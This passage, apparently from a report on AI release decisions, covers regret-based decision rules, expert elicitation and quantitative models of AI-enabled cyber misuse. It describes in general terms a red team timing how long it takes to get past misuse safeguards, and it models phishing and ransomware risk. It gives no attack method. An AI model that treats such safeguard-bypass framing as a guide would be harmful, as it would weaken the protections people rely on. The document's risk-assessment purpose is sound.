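If the developer is sure that the base rate is between 0.1% and 5%, the maximum regret is 4.05 for always releasing, 0.90 for always withholding and 0.15 for following the evaluation. The developer should follow the evaluation, even though it has no value at either end of the range, because either of the other policies could be a much larger mistake. Following the evaluation would still have the lowest maximum regret if testing each candidate cost up to about 0.75 times the loss from withholding a safe model.

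This is a strong argument for the evaluation, and it doesn't require knowing how likely each base rate is. A more pessimistic rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Here maximin favors withholding every model, which has a worst-case loss of 1.00, compared with 1.10 for following the evaluation. But maximin ignores how much better the developer could have done by releasing safe models.

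However, the minimax-regret rule depends heavily on the upper limit set for the base rate. If the developer raises that limit from 5% to 50%, the maximum regret from following the evaluation is 9.55, while the maximum from always withholding stays at 0.90. The rule favors always withholding once the upper limit passes about 8.6%. Lowering the bottom limit from 0.1% to zero makes almost no difference. People who want to release a model could therefore argue for a low upper limit, and people who want to withhold it could argue for a high one. The rule can't resolve this dispute because it gives an unlikely upper limit as much weight as a likely one.

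Manski shows that a planner can sometimes reduce the largest regret by splitting a population between two treatments, which limits the damage if either is the wrong choice. With an upper limit of 50%, a developer could release a random 8.6% of the models that pass and withhold the rest. This would lower the largest regret only from 0.90 to 0.82, and the random release would be hard to defend to anyone harmed by a released model.

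Restricted release is a better hedge. The hypothetical restriction from earlier leaves 10% of the harm and gives up 30% of the benefit. If the developer restricts the models that pass and withholds those that fail, its largest regret for base rates between 0.1% and 50% is about 0.69. The largest regret for always withholding is now 0.94, slightly higher than before because restriction makes a better policy available at low base rates. The evaluation is therefore again worth using, even with the higher limit.

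### Asking experts and modelling the path to harm

Experts may find it easier to estimate how often phishing emails succeed than what share of AI models are harmful. Researchers have therefore tried to divide the path from a model to a disaster into steps, estimate each one, and combine the estimates.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. In the paper's phishing example, the variables include how well the AI writes and how well email filters work, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. New evidence about one variable, such as a better evaluation result, updates the probabilities of the others.

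Expert estimates can supplement scarce data, and they count for more when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of employees would open a certain email, but only 10% of 80 employees open it in a trial. If the expert's view counts as much as 20 observations, the combined estimate is 14%. If it counts as much as 80, the combined estimate is 20%.

The network is only an illustration and gives no numerical estimate of risk, so nobody can yet measure how sensitive its output would be to its inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the inputs to see which matter most. They also point out that there is no standard way to turn evaluation results into probabilities, a step that a release decision would depend on.

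*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly damage from each of nine types of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It then estimates how these figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks from two benchmarks.

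Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one type, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each figure, discussed their reasons with each other, then revised their answers. The researchers also asked a language model to play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimates of the added risk were much higher than the model's and could be more than ten times as high.

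The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities, where their estimates diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is probably the best reason to build such a model now.

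A developer could estimate the probability that a model is harmful by running the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs and counting how often the extra harm exceeds the stated level. The result would depend on whether errors in the inputs tend to go in the same direction. Suppose the central estimate of harm is a tenth of the stated level, and each of the four factors could plausibly be half or double its central estimate. If the errors are independent, the probability is about 0.3%, and in the running example the developer should follow the evaluation. If all four errors always go in the same direction, the probability is about 9%, and the developer should withhold the model. Murray and colleagues partly allow for such shared errors by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so that an expert who is pessimistic about every factor is still pessimistic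 about all of them in the simulation.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) links expert estimates more directly to a decision. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk from a model with dangerous capabilities below a set threshold. It pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts estimate how many novices would attempt an attack each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

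The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If an attacker would need 50 days to reach a certain point with an unprotected model and another 60 to get past the safeguards, reaching that point with the protected model takes 110 days, and fewer attackers will persist that long. The developer uses this delay to estimate the annual harm with the protected model, then subtracts the harm it would expect if it didn't release the model.

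The developer also decides in advance what to do with the result. It won't release the model if the estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and if the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after the appearance of an attack that defeats all the safeguards, so one month is quick enough, but it would be too slow for an attack that a novice could carry out in days.

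The estimated harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If experts are wrong by a factor of three on each, in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of nine. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Using cautious values for every input would make underestimating the risk less likely, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily.

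Experts are worth consulting mainly because they can use evidence about the particular model and its safeguards, which matters when past models are a poor guide. But their answers may seem more precise than they are. Dominitz and Manski argue that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another. Experts' estimates are therefore more useful for setting a plausible range for the base rate than for producing a single figure.

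### Assessing a proposed evaluation step by step

A developer can combine these approaches, as in the following procedure. It uses an invented case in which a developer is considering an evaluation about as accurate as the one in the running example.

1. Name the decision. The developer writes down which model it is considering, which release options it has, who the users would be, and what level of harm would make the model harmful. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, also want decision-makers to show that they can explain, question and revise the safety argument, and to record what they don't understand. They have designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

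2. Record the default choice. Here, the developer would withhold the model if it didn't run the evaluation. The evaluation can therefore improve the decision only if some result would lead the developer to release the model, with or without restrictions.

3. State the costs. The people responsible agree that releasing a harmful model would be between 50 and 200 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If they find this hard to express as a number, they could consider how much more they would regret one mistake than the other. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* proposes using regret in this way to find out what medical decision-makers prefer.

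4. Bound the accuracy. The evaluation flags 80 of 100 positive controls and passes 90 of 100 models known to be safe. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 71% to 87% for sensitivity and from 82% to 95% for specificity. The developer widens them if the controls are versions of one another or are easier to classify than the new model.

5. Compute the useful range. With a loss ratio of 100 and the measured accuracy, it runs from 0.12% to 4.3%. With the lowest sensitivity and specificity in the intervals, it shrinks to between 0.25% and 2.7%.

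6. Vary the assumptions. If the loss ratio could be anywhere from 50 to 200 and the accuracy could also be at its lowest, the evaluation is certain to be useful only between about 0.5% and 1.4%. Experts put the base rate between 0.5% and 6%, so the developer compares regrets. With the measured accuracy and a loss ratio of 100, the largest regret is 0.35 for following the evaluation and 0.80 for withholding every model. With the lowest accuracy and a loss ratio of 200, the figures are 2.71 and 0.53. Either change alone is enough to make withholding the better choice, so a pass isn't a safe basis for unrestricted release. Restricting the models that pass and withholding those that fail does much better. With the same invented restriction as before, its largest regret is about 0.21 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

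7. Set the action for each result in advance. The developer commits to a restricted release if the model passes and to withholding it if the model fails. If something goes wrong with the test, for example because the model had seen the answers during training, the developer keeps to its default and withholds the model until it can repeat the test. It also writes down what would make it reconsider, such as a new way round the safeguards or evidence that the restriction leaves more than 10% of the harm.
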